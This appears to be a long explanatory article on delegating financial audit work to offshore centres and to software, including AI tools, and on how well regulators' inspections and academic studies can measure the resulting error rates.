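# Relying on AI verification: lessons from audit offshoring and decision aids

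## How an audit is done and which parts are delegated

In an audit of financial statements, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts and issues a short report giving its opinion on them. The partner who signs the report does only a small part of the checking. Junior staff do much of the rest, and firms have long delegated some of it to offices abroad or to aids such as checklists and scoring formulas, and more recently to AI systems. How much this delegation affects whether errors are caught depends on which part of the audit is delegated.

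### What the opinion asserts

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Under its standard on the auditor's report, *AS 3101*, a clean opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under the applicable accounting rules.

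A misstatement is an error or omission in the financial statements, accidental or deliberate, and it is material if it could change a user's decision. Financial statements can therefore contain many small errors and still receive a clean opinion. The model report in the standard also states that management is responsible for the accounts and that the auditor examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning that nobody looked at every transaction. The audit gives the reader reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, on the auditor's general responsibilities, defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Even a properly conducted audit will occasionally miss a large misstatement.

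### One procedure, from plan to signature

Suppose a company that maintains lifts has recorded $1 million of revenue from 1,000 service contracts. The auditor wants to know whether that revenue is real and whether it was recorded in the right amount and year.

The auditor first plans the test, and the choice of which records to start from affects which errors it can find. Checking recorded contracts for support can expose revenue that should not be there, but not sales that the company left out, because those are not on the list. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, suggests starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales; the lift company's auditor could use engineers' visit logs. The auditor also examines every contract big enough to matter by itself and samples from the rest.

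Then the preparer, the person or system that performs the procedure, opens each contract in the sample. The preparer compares the customer, price and service period with the ledger and looks for terms that would delay the revenue, such as a free first year or a right to cancel. The contract and the record of the customer's payment are audit evidence, the information that supports the auditor's conclusion. Standards require "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", which means enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. Regulators use this phrase when they criticise an audit.

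The preparer is also supposed to exercise professional skepticism, which means having a questioning mind and critically assessing the evidence. The PCAOB says this includes assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and refusing to settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. Skepticism also requires acting on doubts. A preparer who feels uneasy about a contract signed on the last day of the year at an odd price should follow up, for example by asking the customer whether a side agreement exists, rather than just tick the box.

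Suppose the preparer tests every twentieth contract, 50 in all, and finds $3,000 of overstated revenue. The auditor projects this error to the whole population, which gives $3,000 ÷ (50/1,000) = $60,000. *AS 2315* uses these figures in a worked example. The auditor then compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, the most error the account can contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially misstated. Elsewhere, the standard gives $50,000 as an example of this limit for a $1 million balance. A projected error of $10,000 would be well below that limit, but the lift company's $60,000 exceeds it, so more work or a correction is needed.

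The preparer records the procedure, the evidence and the conclusion in a workpaper, which a reviewer checks before the audit relies on it. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the reviewer evaluates whether the preparer did and documented the work, whether the procedure met its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The supervisor should already have told the preparer what the test was for and what about the company might affect it. How closely to supervise depends on the risk of misstatement and the preparer's knowledge and skill, among other factors.

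The engagement partner, who ranks above the reviewer, leads the audit and is responsible for its quality. Others may help the partner supervise, but the partner remains fully responsible and must personally review enough of the file to decide whether the significant judgments were sound and the evidence supports the opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, an engagement quality reviewer, usually another partner, then talks to the team, reads documentation and evaluates the team's main judgments, including what it did about the misstatements it found. The client may not use the audit report until this reviewer approves issuing it.

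Reviewers do a lot of checking, but they mostly check the workpapers. The preparer may be the only person in the chain who has read the lift contracts. If the preparer overlooks a cancellation clause, the workpaper will look the same as one for a contract that deserved to pass. Reviewers are well placed to notice a missing step or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but someone would have to go back to the contract to notice the clause.

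The chain does not always work as described. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, inspected 14 audits by the firm BDO for its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). In one audit, the team had not adequately documented its assessment of the contract terms for a sample of revenue items, the same test as in the lift-company example. In three, the partner or the quality reviewer had not sufficiently reviewed and challenged key areas.

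### The audit risk model

Auditors reason about the chance of a wrong opinion with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the three factors in this risk. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures also miss it.

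The standard calls audit risk a "function" of its components and does not say that they are multiplied. The product form is common in teaching and practice, and *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, an article from TSCPA, an American accountants' society, describes the first two factors as multiplying in this way. The numbers that people put into the formula are judgments and are rarely measured.

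Suppose the lift company's inherent risk is 80%, because the contracts have awkward terms, and its control risk is 50%. The risk that a material misstatement reaches the auditor is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the firm will accept an audit risk of 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5%, so the procedures can miss at most one in eight of these misstatements. If the firm delegates the contract reading to a preparer who misses one in four, audit risk rises to 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%, twice what the firm meant to accept, even though the company has not changed. With a preparer who missed only one in sixteen, audit risk would be 2.5%, half the accepted level.

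Delegation therefore affects detection risk. Inherent and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. According to the PCAOB, detection risk depends on how effective the audit procedures are and whether the auditor applies them with due care. Changing who does the work affects the care with which procedures are applied, and introducing software often also affects how effective they are.

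Firms also use aids to assess the company's risk, and an error in that assessment can lead to the same result. If a scoring model puts the combined inherent and control risk at 0.2 when it is 0.4, the team will accept a detection risk of 25% and plan a lighter test. True audit risk is again 10%, even though everyone performed the planned procedures perfectly.

### Delegating to people and delegating to tools

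An offshore centre is a unit abroad that performs audit work for onshore teams. American sources use the term "shared service centers", which may also be domestic. The FRC's *Offshore delivery centres* (2024) describes the traditional arrangement, in which onshore teams send out routine work that needs little judgment, usually from a "catalogue" of tasks the firm has already defined. A typical task, according to the PCAOB's *Observations From the Target Team's 2022 Inspections* (2023), is testing the arithmetic of schedules that the company prepared. For the lift company, the centre might add up the contract list and check the prices against the ledger.

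Under the extended team model, by contrast, offshore staff join the audit team and may do judgmental work, such as deciding whether an unusual clause delays recognition of the revenue. As offshoring has grown, the arrangements have become harder to tell apart. PCAOB inspectors found that none of the four largest US firms limited how risky the work sent to their centres could be, and that the centres performed procedures in complex areas. All four firms kept the final review of workpapers onshore.

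Decision aids range from checklists to AI systems that guide or supply part of an auditor's judgment. An auditor using a checklist still does all the examining. A scoring model ranks items or clients by risk, which determines where the auditor looks. The PCAOB describes a team that used a tool to rate the risk of a company's revenue transactions for the whole period, then picked the higher-risk ones to test. Analytics software searches complete sets of records for unusual patterns. In another audit covered by the same PCAOB inspections, it found a material cash entry that contained a misstatement.

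Generative AI, which produces text and other content, can draft the workpaper. The FRC reported in July 2026 that some firms were deploying it to perform procedures and write documentation. The FRC also expected agentic AI, which coordinates several tasks towards a goal by itself, to appear in audits soon. In the audits it had inspected, transaction scoring and automated matching of evidence were increasingly common, but use of generative AI was limited. Nearly all of those audits were for financial years ending between June 2024 and May 2025, so the inspection results lag well behind current practice.

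Delegating to a person and delegating to a tool both leave someone onshore relying on work they did not do, but the safeguards differ. A supervisor can brief and question an offshore auditor. Under *AS 1201*, each member of an audit team must also raise significant concerns with the appropriate people, a duty that a checklist or scoring model cannot have. For tools, firms rely on certification, a process for confirming that a tool is reliable and suitable for a stated use. The two kinds of delegation overlap, because offshore staff use the firm's approved software, and one firm the PCAOB visited had built a tool solely for its service center.

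One large advantage of tools is that they can check every item. If five of the 1,000 lift contracts contain the problem clause, a random sample of 50 has only about a 23% chance of including any of them. Software that reads all 1,000 removes this sampling risk, but not what auditors call nonsampling risk. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure was the wrong one or because the auditor did not recognise the error. Software that cannot interpret the clause will pass all five contracts, and reading the recorded contracts will not reveal any that were never recorded.

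### Counting the errors that audits catch and miss

Whether delegation raises or lowers detection risk is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the misstatements that audits missed. Researchers and regulators use four substitutes for such a list.

Experimenters plant known errors, called seeded errors, in test material, such as five faulty contracts among fifty, and count how many a person or tool finds. The advantage is that they know the true number of errors. If they also count false alarms, they can distinguish a reader who spots errors accurately from one who flags everything. These tests are less realistic than actual audits because participants may expect to find errors, the material is short, and there is often no client to argue with and no reviewer to catch missed errors. They also cover only the kinds of error that the experimenters thought to plant.

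Proposed adjustments are the corrections that auditors ask a company to make before it publishes its accounts. They show how many errors auditors caught in a real audit, but not how many there were to catch. A team that proposes ten adjustments may be more alert than a team that proposes two, or may have a client with messier books. The details are usually in confidential audit files, so researchers depend on firms for access.

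A restatement occurs when a company corrects accounts it has already published. If the misstatement was material, the PCAOB requires explanatory language in the auditor's report. Restatements are the most direct public evidence that an audit missed an error. But someone has to discover the error first, sometimes years later, and if nobody ever does, the audit counts as a success. A restatement also does not show whether the preparer, the tool or the partner made the mistake, or whether anyone violated the standards, which require reasonable rather than absolute assurance.

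Inspection deficiencies are the most plentiful of these data and the easiest to misread. An inspection deficiency is a regulator's finding that audit work fell short of the standards. In the PCAOB's most serious category, Part I.A of its inspection reports, the firm issued its audit report without sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. This finding concerns the evidence, and the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026) cautions that, unless the opinion itself was incorrect, a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were materially misstated. Inspectors often cannot know whether they were, because they work from the auditor's retained file and the company's public disclosures and have no direct access to the company's management or books. In Britain, the FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023) gives the same warning even for the lowest of its four grades, "significant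 improvements required".

Poor audit work and misstated accounts do sometimes occur together. In one of the BDO audits, the FRC found that the auditors had failed to identify a material misstatement because their work on the value of a parent company's investments was inadequate. The opposite case is harder to detect, because a thorough-looking file on a cleverly forged contract may well pass inspection.

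Deficiency rates are also hard to generalise from. Both regulators choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among inspected audits may differ from the rate among all audits. This may matter less than it sounds, since the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms in its latest cycle and found no significant difference in quality. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the inspector can change as well as the audits. At the four largest US firms, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, put the odds that chance explains the last drop at 1 in 14,000 and noted that the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%.

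Kramer suspects that the regulator, which has a largely new board and a smaller budget, has become more lenient. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Some real improvement is also plausible, since the deficiency rate was already falling, and the published rates cannot separate the two explanations. If a firm expanded its use of AI or offshore staff between 2024 and 2025, a much better inspection record would therefore be poor evidence that the delegation had worked. It is safer to compare audits with more and less delegation within the same inspection year, though deficiencies still measure how well the team supported its opinion, and only indirectly how many errors it missed.

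## Deciding which audit work to send offshore, and how that work has turned out

Large audit firms first sent abroad tasks that almost anyone with accounting training could do, and some now send work that requires real judgment. The evidence on quality is fairly reassuring, with one notable exception. But there is less of it than first appears, and hardly any of it separates the work requiring judgment from the routine tasks.

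### From routine tasks to extended teams

In 2007 Brian Daugherty, an accounting academic, attended a forum at KPMG and heard about a pilot programme to move repetitive, low-risk tasks to offices abroad. He and his colleague Denise Dickins then interviewed partners at the Big Four audit firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). All four were already quietly sending such work abroad to some extent, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

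Aschauer and Quick (2024) concluded in *Implementing shared service centres in Big 4 audit firms* that firms set up the centres mainly for economic reasons, including easier recruitment and staffing. They interviewed 25 people in seven European countries, 16 of them Big Four partners. The interviewees were divided on quality, and standardisation came up as both a benefit and a difficulty. Senior staff at five British firms described similar pressures in *Trends in outsourcing and offshoring* (2024), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. They said that new regulation had added audit hours since 2016, firms could not replace the qualified staff who left after the pandemic, and remote work had become normal.

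The same firms described two ways of organising the work. In a "ticketing" system, the onshore team sends out a routine task and the next available person at the centre picks it up. In an "extended team" model, a named person at the centre joins the audit team. The lift company's auditor could send a ticket asking someone to agree the year-end cash balance to the bank's records, which requires almost no knowledge of lifts. But a preparer deciding whether a cancellation clause delays revenue has to know how the company sells its contracts, whether customers have used such clauses before and what management has said about them. Judgmental work tends to go to the extended team because a named member can build up that knowledge over the months of an audit, unlike someone working through a queue of tickets.

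Audit firms vary a lot in how much work they send offshore. The PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) describes one US firm that wanted all its audit teams to increase their use of its service center to about 20% of total audit hours. Another firm's use of its centers rose by about 28% during 2023, to about 84,000 hours, or roughly 6% of the hours it spent auditing listed companies and broker-dealers. If that growth rate continued and total hours stayed flat, the second firm would reach 20% in about five years.

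Some British figures are higher. ICAEW heard that some firms now often outsource 30–40% of audit hours, and about a quarter of the staff in KPMG's UK audit practice work offshore, according to the trade magazine The Accountant. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ICAEW counts outside contractors in Britain as outsourcing and the KPMG figure is a share of staff rather than hours. Half of the mid-tier firms that answered an ICAEW survey in 2024 had also offshored or outsourced at least one service. Among firms that used offshoring, the hours sent abroad had grown by 86% in three years, and the firms expected them to grow by another 71% in the next three. That would more than triple the hours in six years, though they include tax and bookkeeping as well as audit.

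The kind of work sent offshore has changed more slowly than the amount. In late 2024 the PCAOB still described it as mainly low-risk and low-judgment, but its inspectors were seeing centers do more testing of manual controls and of IT general controls, which cover things like who can change a company's accounting software. Errors in this work can affect other parts of the audit. For example, a team that wrongly believes a manager reviews new lift contracts every month will test too few of them. Testing a manual control also takes some judgment, because a manager may sign a review form without studying the figures.

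By July 2026 the FRC was describing a larger change, in which some firms were moving away from the traditional staffing pyramid of many onshore juniors under a few partners and building remote staff into the onshore team. Firms increasingly asked remote staff to exercise professional judgment, "including on complex audit matters". The regulator told firms to ensure adequate oversight and said it would monitor how the largest ones managed their expanded teams over the next year. It published no evidence that the remote staff had done this work badly. The Accountant reported that two Big Four auditors had told the Financial Times they were worried about the quality of some offshore work, but two anonymous opinions are weak evidence.

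Factors other than risk also affect what goes offshore. The PCAOB interviewed 156 audit leaders and engagement partners at six large US firms, and some raised concerns about pressure on teams to use the centers. One described pressure to get profit margins right, with specific metrics for sending work overseas. Respondents at three firms thought the centers improved quality by standardising work that needs little judgment. Both may be true, because a team under pressure to raise its offshore hours will presumably send the easy work first and then have to find other work to send.

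### The target team's review

The most detailed public account of the US centers comes from the PCAOB's target team, a group of inspectors who study emerging risks across firms. In 2022 they reviewed 20 audits by six large firms. Each was a company's first audit after it went public. Sixteen of the companies had gone public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private business, and the other four through an ordinary share offering. Sixteen of the 20 audits used service centers, though these were not necessarily the audits of the 16 SPAC companies.

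The inspectors also visited the four largest firms' centers, in the United States during 2022 and in India in early 2023. They looked at how teams assigned and explained the work, how the centers checked it, whom the centers hired, and how the firms handled independence and data security.

The PCAOB reports that the lead partner on each audit decided what the center would do, and that formal reporting lines connected the center to the US firm. The firms did not limit how risky this work could be, even in judgmental areas, but they kept the final review of workpapers onshore. Center staff could speak to the client, but the US team controlled how much, and in most cases the firm required a US team member to take part. The firms included the centers in their internal inspections, and three firms periodically checked that center staff followed personal independence rules, such as limits on owning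 shares in a client. Some US teams were unsure whether they had to use the centers.

The inspectors found no deficiencies in this area. They thought some practices might have improved quality, such as asking for the same center staff each year and adding a layer of review inside the center.

These firms let the partner decide which work to send offshore and controlled that delegation through final review. This is defensible, because the partner knows the client and a firm-wide limit would be crude. But it relies heavily on a final reviewer who may never open the contracts.

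The finding of no deficiencies also covers only how firms used and supervised the centers, not whether all 16 audits that used them were sound. The same inspectors found deficiencies in four of the 20 audits. All four were of companies that had merged with SPACs, and all the deficiencies concerned revenue. For example, some auditors had not tested the labour hours that a company used to calculate its revenue, or had done too little to test its estimate of how complete its projects were. The PCAOB does not say who did the deficient work. Because four of the 20 audits did not use a center, anywhere from none to all four of the deficient audits could have used one.

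### How much zero failures in 16 can rule out

If we generously count the review as 16 separate tests of offshore work with no failures, we can calculate the highest failure rate compatible with that result.

If each audit fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of n audits fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

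(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 16, this gives p = 1 − 0.829, so the review is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 17%. If the true rate were 10%, inspectors would have had about a 19% chance of seeing no failures in 16 audits. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 audits without a failure, and bringing it below 1% would take 299.

Even the 17% bound assumes that the inspectors chose at random from audits that use offshore centers, but they chose large firms' audits of newly listed companies. These audits may have been harder than average, which would make a clean result more impressive. The teams may also have been unusually careful. All 20 consulted their firm's technical experts and brought in valuation specialists, though firm policy did not require the specialists. There is no way to tell which effect was larger, so the bound does not apply to offshore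 work in general.

The formula is also valid only if the 16 results are independent, but the firms' teams share centers, training and software. If a center trained its staff badly, several audits would probably suffer. In the extreme case where all of a firm's audits succeed or fail together, the six firms provide at most six independent results, and the bound rises to at least 39%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that inspectors would have noticed every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 34%. They may notice less than half of the failures that matter most, because when a cancellation clause is overlooked, for example, nothing in the file they read shows it.

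### Two archival studies with different answers

Studies of historical data can cover far more audits than inspectors can. Sherwood (2025), in *Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams*, used proprietary data on individual audits to compare teams that relied more and less on offshore centers. Almost every Big Four audit used the centers, and their share of audit hours had risen in recent years. Audits that relied on them more had fewer total hours and lower fees. Sherwood found no evidence that these audits were of lower quality, and concluded that the centers cut costs without sacrificing quality.

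This is the best evidence that offshoring as the Big Four practised it did no great harm, because it covers actual audits and measures how much each one relied on the centers. But teams do not choose at random what to send, and that alone can hide a harmful effect. Suppose that with little offshoring, auditors miss a material error in 2% of audits of simple companies and 6% of audits of complex ones, and that heavy offshoring raises these rates to 3% and 9%. If 90% of heavily offshored audits are of simple companies, auditors miss an error in 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 9% = 3.6% of them. If the other audits are split evenly between simple and complex companies, the rate for those is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%. The heavily offshored audits then have a slightly lower miss rate, even though offshoring has made audits of both kinds of company worse.

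Researchers can adjust for a company's size and complexity, which would expose the problem in this example. It is harder to adjust for things the partner knows that aren't in any database, such as that a client's finance director gives evasive answers. The bias can also make offshoring look worse than it is, because an overstretched team may send more work offshore and also make more mistakes onshore.

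A null result may also reflect which steps partners sent offshore within each audit. If they sent the steps least likely to go wrong, the result shows that they chose sensibly, but it doesn't justify sending the steps they kept. Nearly every audit in Sherwood's study used the centers, so the study mainly compares more use with less and shows little about how audits would have turned out with no offshore work.

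Rare outcomes cause a different problem, because only very large studies can reliably detect modest changes in them. In the most serious restatements, known as "Big R" restatements, a company has to reissue earlier accounts because they contained a material error. The rate of these was about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). A hypothetical study might compare 500 heavily offshored audits with 500 lightly offshored ones. If heavy use raised the restatement rate from 3% to 4%, the expected numbers of restatements would be 20 and 15. Chance often produces a gap that large, so a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times in five would take about 5,300 audits in each group.

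More common outcomes need smaller samples. If 20% of audits have an inspection deficiency, about 630 audits in each group would be enough to detect a rise of one third with the same reliability, although deficiencies are a less direct measure of missed errors. "No evidence of lower quality" can therefore mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval around the estimate helps tell these apart, so anyone who relies on a null result should look at it first.

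Some harm would also take years to appear, though it may appear sooner if the company changes auditors. The PCAOB found that just under 30% of Big R restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditors in an average year. Perhaps new auditors notice what the old ones missed, or perhaps troubled companies change auditors more often. If the first explanation is even partly right, an offshore preparer's mistake could stay hidden until the client changes firms. If onshore staff are no longer learning basic tests, as partners worry, the effects would take even longer to show up in the data.

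In the working paper *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality*, Kroeger (2024) found, less encouragingly, that clients' restatements increased after their accounting firms launched an offshoring model, and that the quality of their tax reporting fell marginally. Kroeger used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in restatements among a firm's clients after the launch and subtracts the change over the same period among comparable clients whose firms did not launch at that time. Kroeger made this comparison separately for each group of launches before pooling the results, and weighted the comparison clients to resemble the affected ones.

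The increase was mainly in revision restatements, which correct errors too small to have made the earlier accounts materially wrong. The company therefore adjusts the old figures in its next report without reissuing the originals. The result suggests that auditors let more small errors through, but is weaker evidence that they gave more wrong opinions. Still, a preparer who misses small errors may eventually miss a large one.

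The design reduces the selection problem somewhat, because a firm's decision to start offshoring is less likely to depend on one client's accounts than a partner's decision to send work offshore. But firms do not start at random times. Kroeger also found that they gained clients and local market share after they started, and a fast-growing firm may make more mistakes wherever its staff work.

The two studies can both be right. Kroeger describes the result as initial lapses in quality, which fits a firm that is still learning to use a new center. By the time offshoring was nearly universal at the Big Four, the firms had had years to fix such problems. ICAEW's interviewees also stressed the need to build centers slowly at first. The findings on fees are compatible too. Fees rose after launches in Kroeger's study and were lower with heavier use in Sherwood's, but a firm might charge more as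 it gains market share and still charge less for the audits where it sends the most work abroad.

Sherwood's peer-reviewed comparison is more relevant to a mature center whose work has changed little. Kroeger's result is the better warning for a firm that is opening a center or giving an existing one a new type of work. The extended team model looks more like the second case, because staff who are experienced at bank reconciliations are beginners at judging contract terms.

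### What the inspection and restatement trends add

*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that serious restatements have been fairly uncommon in the United States since 2007 and seem to be getting rarer. The market value that investors lost when companies disclosed them came to only about 0.025% of average annual market value. This makes a large and widespread failure of offshore work unlikely, unless most of the resulting errors are still undiscovered. Offshoring could still have done modest harm that better software or better company controls more than offset.

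Inspection results are less helpful because they could be used to argue either for or against offshoring. The PCAOB reported rising deficiencies in the years after 2020, while firms were also increasing their offshore work. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reported that the Big Four's results then improved remarkably between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles. If firms kept to their plans, offshore work was still growing then.

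In Britain, 79% of the 116 audits that the FRC inspected in 2025/26 needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. Impairment, which means writing down assets that have lost value, remained a common weakness. Inspectors had findings on it in 49% of the audits where they examined it, most often about how auditors challenged management's assumptions. The FRC breaks these results down by firm and by accounting area, but not by where the preparers worked, so they don't show whether the weak work was done in Britain or offshore.

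Comparing firms does not solve this. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have built up large offshore operations over more than a decade, and at least 89% of their inspected audits had good results, compared with 46% at firms outside the six largest. The gap can't be attributed to offshoring, because the largest firms have also been under FRC supervision for longer and have more mature quality systems, and the 46% comes from only 13 inspections.

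In 2024 the PCAOB proposed that firms publish a measure of their use of shared service centers. RSM US, an audit firm, objected that using the centers does not by itself indicate high or low quality and that the measure had a built-in negative bias. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards* lists the eight areas the board finally chose, which include workload, training and restatement history but not use of the centers. RSM was right that the measure alone would not show how good an audit was. But combined with each audit's inspection results and later restatements, it would have let investors and other outsiders check whether heavy use of the centers goes with worse audits.

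### Choosing what to send

Firms usually sort tasks by how much judgment they require. A practical test is whether the team could write down what a correct answer would look like before anyone opens the documents. The team could do this for checking the addition of the lift company's contract list or comparing prices with the ledger, so those tasks suit a ticketing system. Finding terms that are unusual enough to matter fails the test, because the team will not have thought of all of them in advance. If a firm sends that kind of work offshore at all, it should give it to a named team member who knows the client and can ask questions.

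Routine work is not always low-risk, though. The FRC reported that when British firms examined why their auditors had failed to challenge clients enough, one cause they identified was too little attention to areas that seemed routine or lower-risk. Matching customers' payments to lift contracts is repetitive, but it may be the only step that would expose an invented customer. A partner deciding whether to send a task offshore should therefore ask what else in the audit would catch a mistake in it. If nothing would, the partner should keep the task onshore or have someone repeat part of it.

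Whether the firm can measure the quality of the work matters as much as how easy the work is. If a center checks thousands of prices, the firm can have someone else recheck a random sample of 59 from the original documents. If this person reliably spots mistakes and finds none, the firm can be 95% confident that the center's error rate on that batch is below about 5%. No similar test exists for a single impairment judgment, because there is only one item to check and competent people may disagree about the answer. This is another reason to send high-volume work first, and to treat judgmental work as a trial until the firm has a record of results.

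The partner should also consider how splitting a procedure affects the work that stays onshore. Onshore staff often finish procedures that an offshore center has started, according to interviews by Downey (2018), which Aschauer and Quick summarise. Downey also found in an experiment that auditors performed worse when the work seemed less significant to them. A firm that splits a procedure may therefore save some hours but get less careful work on the part that stays onshore. It seems safer to send whole procedures, with a clear point at which responsibility passes back.

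Some limits on offshoring are unrelated to how difficult the work is. ICAEW heard that a few clients strongly dislike offshoring. Firms also have to keep client data secure, and most do so by giving the offshore centre access through a portal, so that the data never leave Britain. Work that has to be done in person, such as counting stock, must stay near the client.

A uniform target for offshore hours is a poor fit because audits differ in how much suitable work they have. A team with a large, simple client might find 20% of its hours in suitable tasks, while a team with a small, complicated client might run out at 5% and have to send work it would rather keep to meet the target. A target can make sense as a forecast for hiring at the offshore center, but the partner should decide how much to send on each audit, and should be able to send less than the target without having to defend the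 profit margin.

Firms should record who performed each procedure and what errors reviewers later found in it. When a batch contains many similar items, they could randomly split it between the center and onshore staff, then have a reviewer check a sample from each group without knowing who did the work. Random assignment would prevent firms from choosing the easier items for the center, the selection problem that makes the archival studies hard to interpret. A large firm handles enough bank reconciliations and price checks to make a useful comparison within one audit season.

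## Briefing and reviewing a remote team

Once a partner decides to send a test offshore, someone has to choose who will do it, explain it, answer questions and check the work. Onshore teams do the same for their own juniors, but a junior who sits with the team also learns a lot by accident. They might overhear, for example, that the client's sales staff have been promising customers free months. A preparer abroad learns only what the team thinks to write down or what the preparer thinks to ask about.

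The FRC's good practice document of April 2024 covers all of these steps, but only for routine work. It leaves out complex or judgmental tasks, extended teams, and offshore staff who deal directly with the client's management, and these are the cases where a poor briefing could do the most harm. The FRC also told firms not to treat its suggestions as a mandatory checklist.

### Choosing the preparer and writing the instruction

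The FRC suggests that firms set criteria for which offshore staff can do which work, such as qualifications, grade, experience and internal accreditation. It also suggests recording accreditation levels in the staff booking system, so that onshore teams can see them when they choose people. The planning section of the audit file should then list the work sent to the offshore centre, taking account of the work's risk and the individuals' skills, and explain any departure from the firm's policy.

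Accreditation can show that someone knows how to test revenue without showing that they know how a particular client earns it. An associate in Germany told Aschauer and Quick that a centre employee who already knew the client took pressure off the team. When the employee was new to the client, or in a first season at the centre, the associate could have done the work himself in less time. Continuity is hard to arrange even onshore. The working paper *Coaching Today's Auditors* (Andiola, Brazel and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that, in US audits, people who were not on the same audit the year before charge about half of the team's hours.

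Audit team members also told Aschauer and Quick that the centre's work was good when the teams explained exactly what they wanted, but that explaining it could take a long time. Reusing last year's instructions is quicker but riskier. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment in which audit staff assessed risk less accurately when their workpapers were already filled in from the prior year. Offshore centres often roll last year's file forward, so an outdated assumption can enter the audit before any testing begins.

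Suppose the lift company's auditor asks a centre to agree the customer, price and service period on 50 contracts to the ledger, agree the payments to the bank, and trace any difference to a supporting document. A preparer could follow this instruction perfectly and still miss that some customers got three months free. In a better instruction, the auditor would explain that the test is meant to find revenue the company should not have recorded, and that sales staff were under pressure to sign customers that year. The auditor would also ask for the reason behind each difference, not just a document that matches it.

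The onshore team loses context too. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) compared audit seniors who completed a questionnaire about a company's controls with seniors who reviewed one completed by somebody else. Those who completed it remembered significantly more about both strengths and weaknesses, and their assessments of control risk were comparable to those of managers at the same firm. If the centre fills in the questionnaire, the onshore senior will have the answers on file but is less likely to remember the relevant one when something odd turns up elsewhere.

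Splitting a test among several people makes this worse. *An exploration of offshoring in audit practice and the potential consequences* (Downey, 2018) found that firms sent basic tasks abroad hoping to give their own staff better opportunities. But those staff may end up finishing work that an offshore centre started, and take less care over it.

Dividing a test between people can also leave nobody with a view of the whole. At the offshore centre, one person checks the prices in the lift contracts and finds nothing wrong. Another notices that some customers paid too little and finds credit notes that explain the gap. The onshore senior has heard rumours about free months but sees only a summary with no exceptions. Someone who knew all of this would probably ask the company about it.

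### Getting questions and findings back onshore

One senior associate told Aschauer and Quick that colleagues in India hesitated to admit they had not understood a task. Another said that misstatements the centre had detected did not always reach the onshore team in a usable form. For the audit, finding an error without passing it on is the same as missing it. If a preparer spots 90% of errors and 90% of those reach the onshore team, the team learns of only 81%, so the share it misses nearly doubles from 10% to 19%.

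The 25 interviewees included partners who ran centres and junior members of onshore teams, but nobody who prepared workpapers at a centre, so these accounts are one-sided. Indian staff who seemed reticent to colleagues in Germany may have been responding reasonably to a vague instruction, especially as they could not ask the client directly. Experiences also varied. One senior associate said that redoing the Indian centre's work took his team about a quarter of the hours the centre had spent on it, or ten hours for a 40-hour task, but he was happy with his firm's German centre. A manager in another interview preferred centre staff to interns for an unfamiliar task, because the centre staff had introductory training and usually stayed longer.

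Still, junior people find it hard to question those with more status. IFAC, the global accountancy federation, summarised research on young auditors questioning more experienced client staff. E-mail made them more willing to ask but did not fully solve the problem. *When 'E' Stands for Error*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, reported that auditors who communicate electronically request more documents but ask fewer critical questions. Both findings concern questions to clients, so they are only suggestive for questions within an audit team. But they give a team reason to worry if a centre asks for plenty of missing invoices and never asks why a contract looks strange.

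The FRC recommends that the two teams agree at the start how they will communicate and use a single workflow tool for requests, progress, queries, issues and feedback. A Spanish partner whose firm had such a tool told Aschauer and Quick that it made coordination "really fantastic", because he could see who was responsible for each task, who supervised it and how far it had got. Such a tool solves the problem of lost e-mails, but it doesn't help when people are too embarrassed to ask questions.

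A team can draw out some of a remote preparer's unspoken doubts by having the preparer explain the task in their own words and return a first batch, such as five of 50 contracts, before starting the rest. It can also require a list of anything that seemed odd, including things the preparer later resolved. Raising doubts then becomes part of the job, and the reviewer can ask about an empty list.

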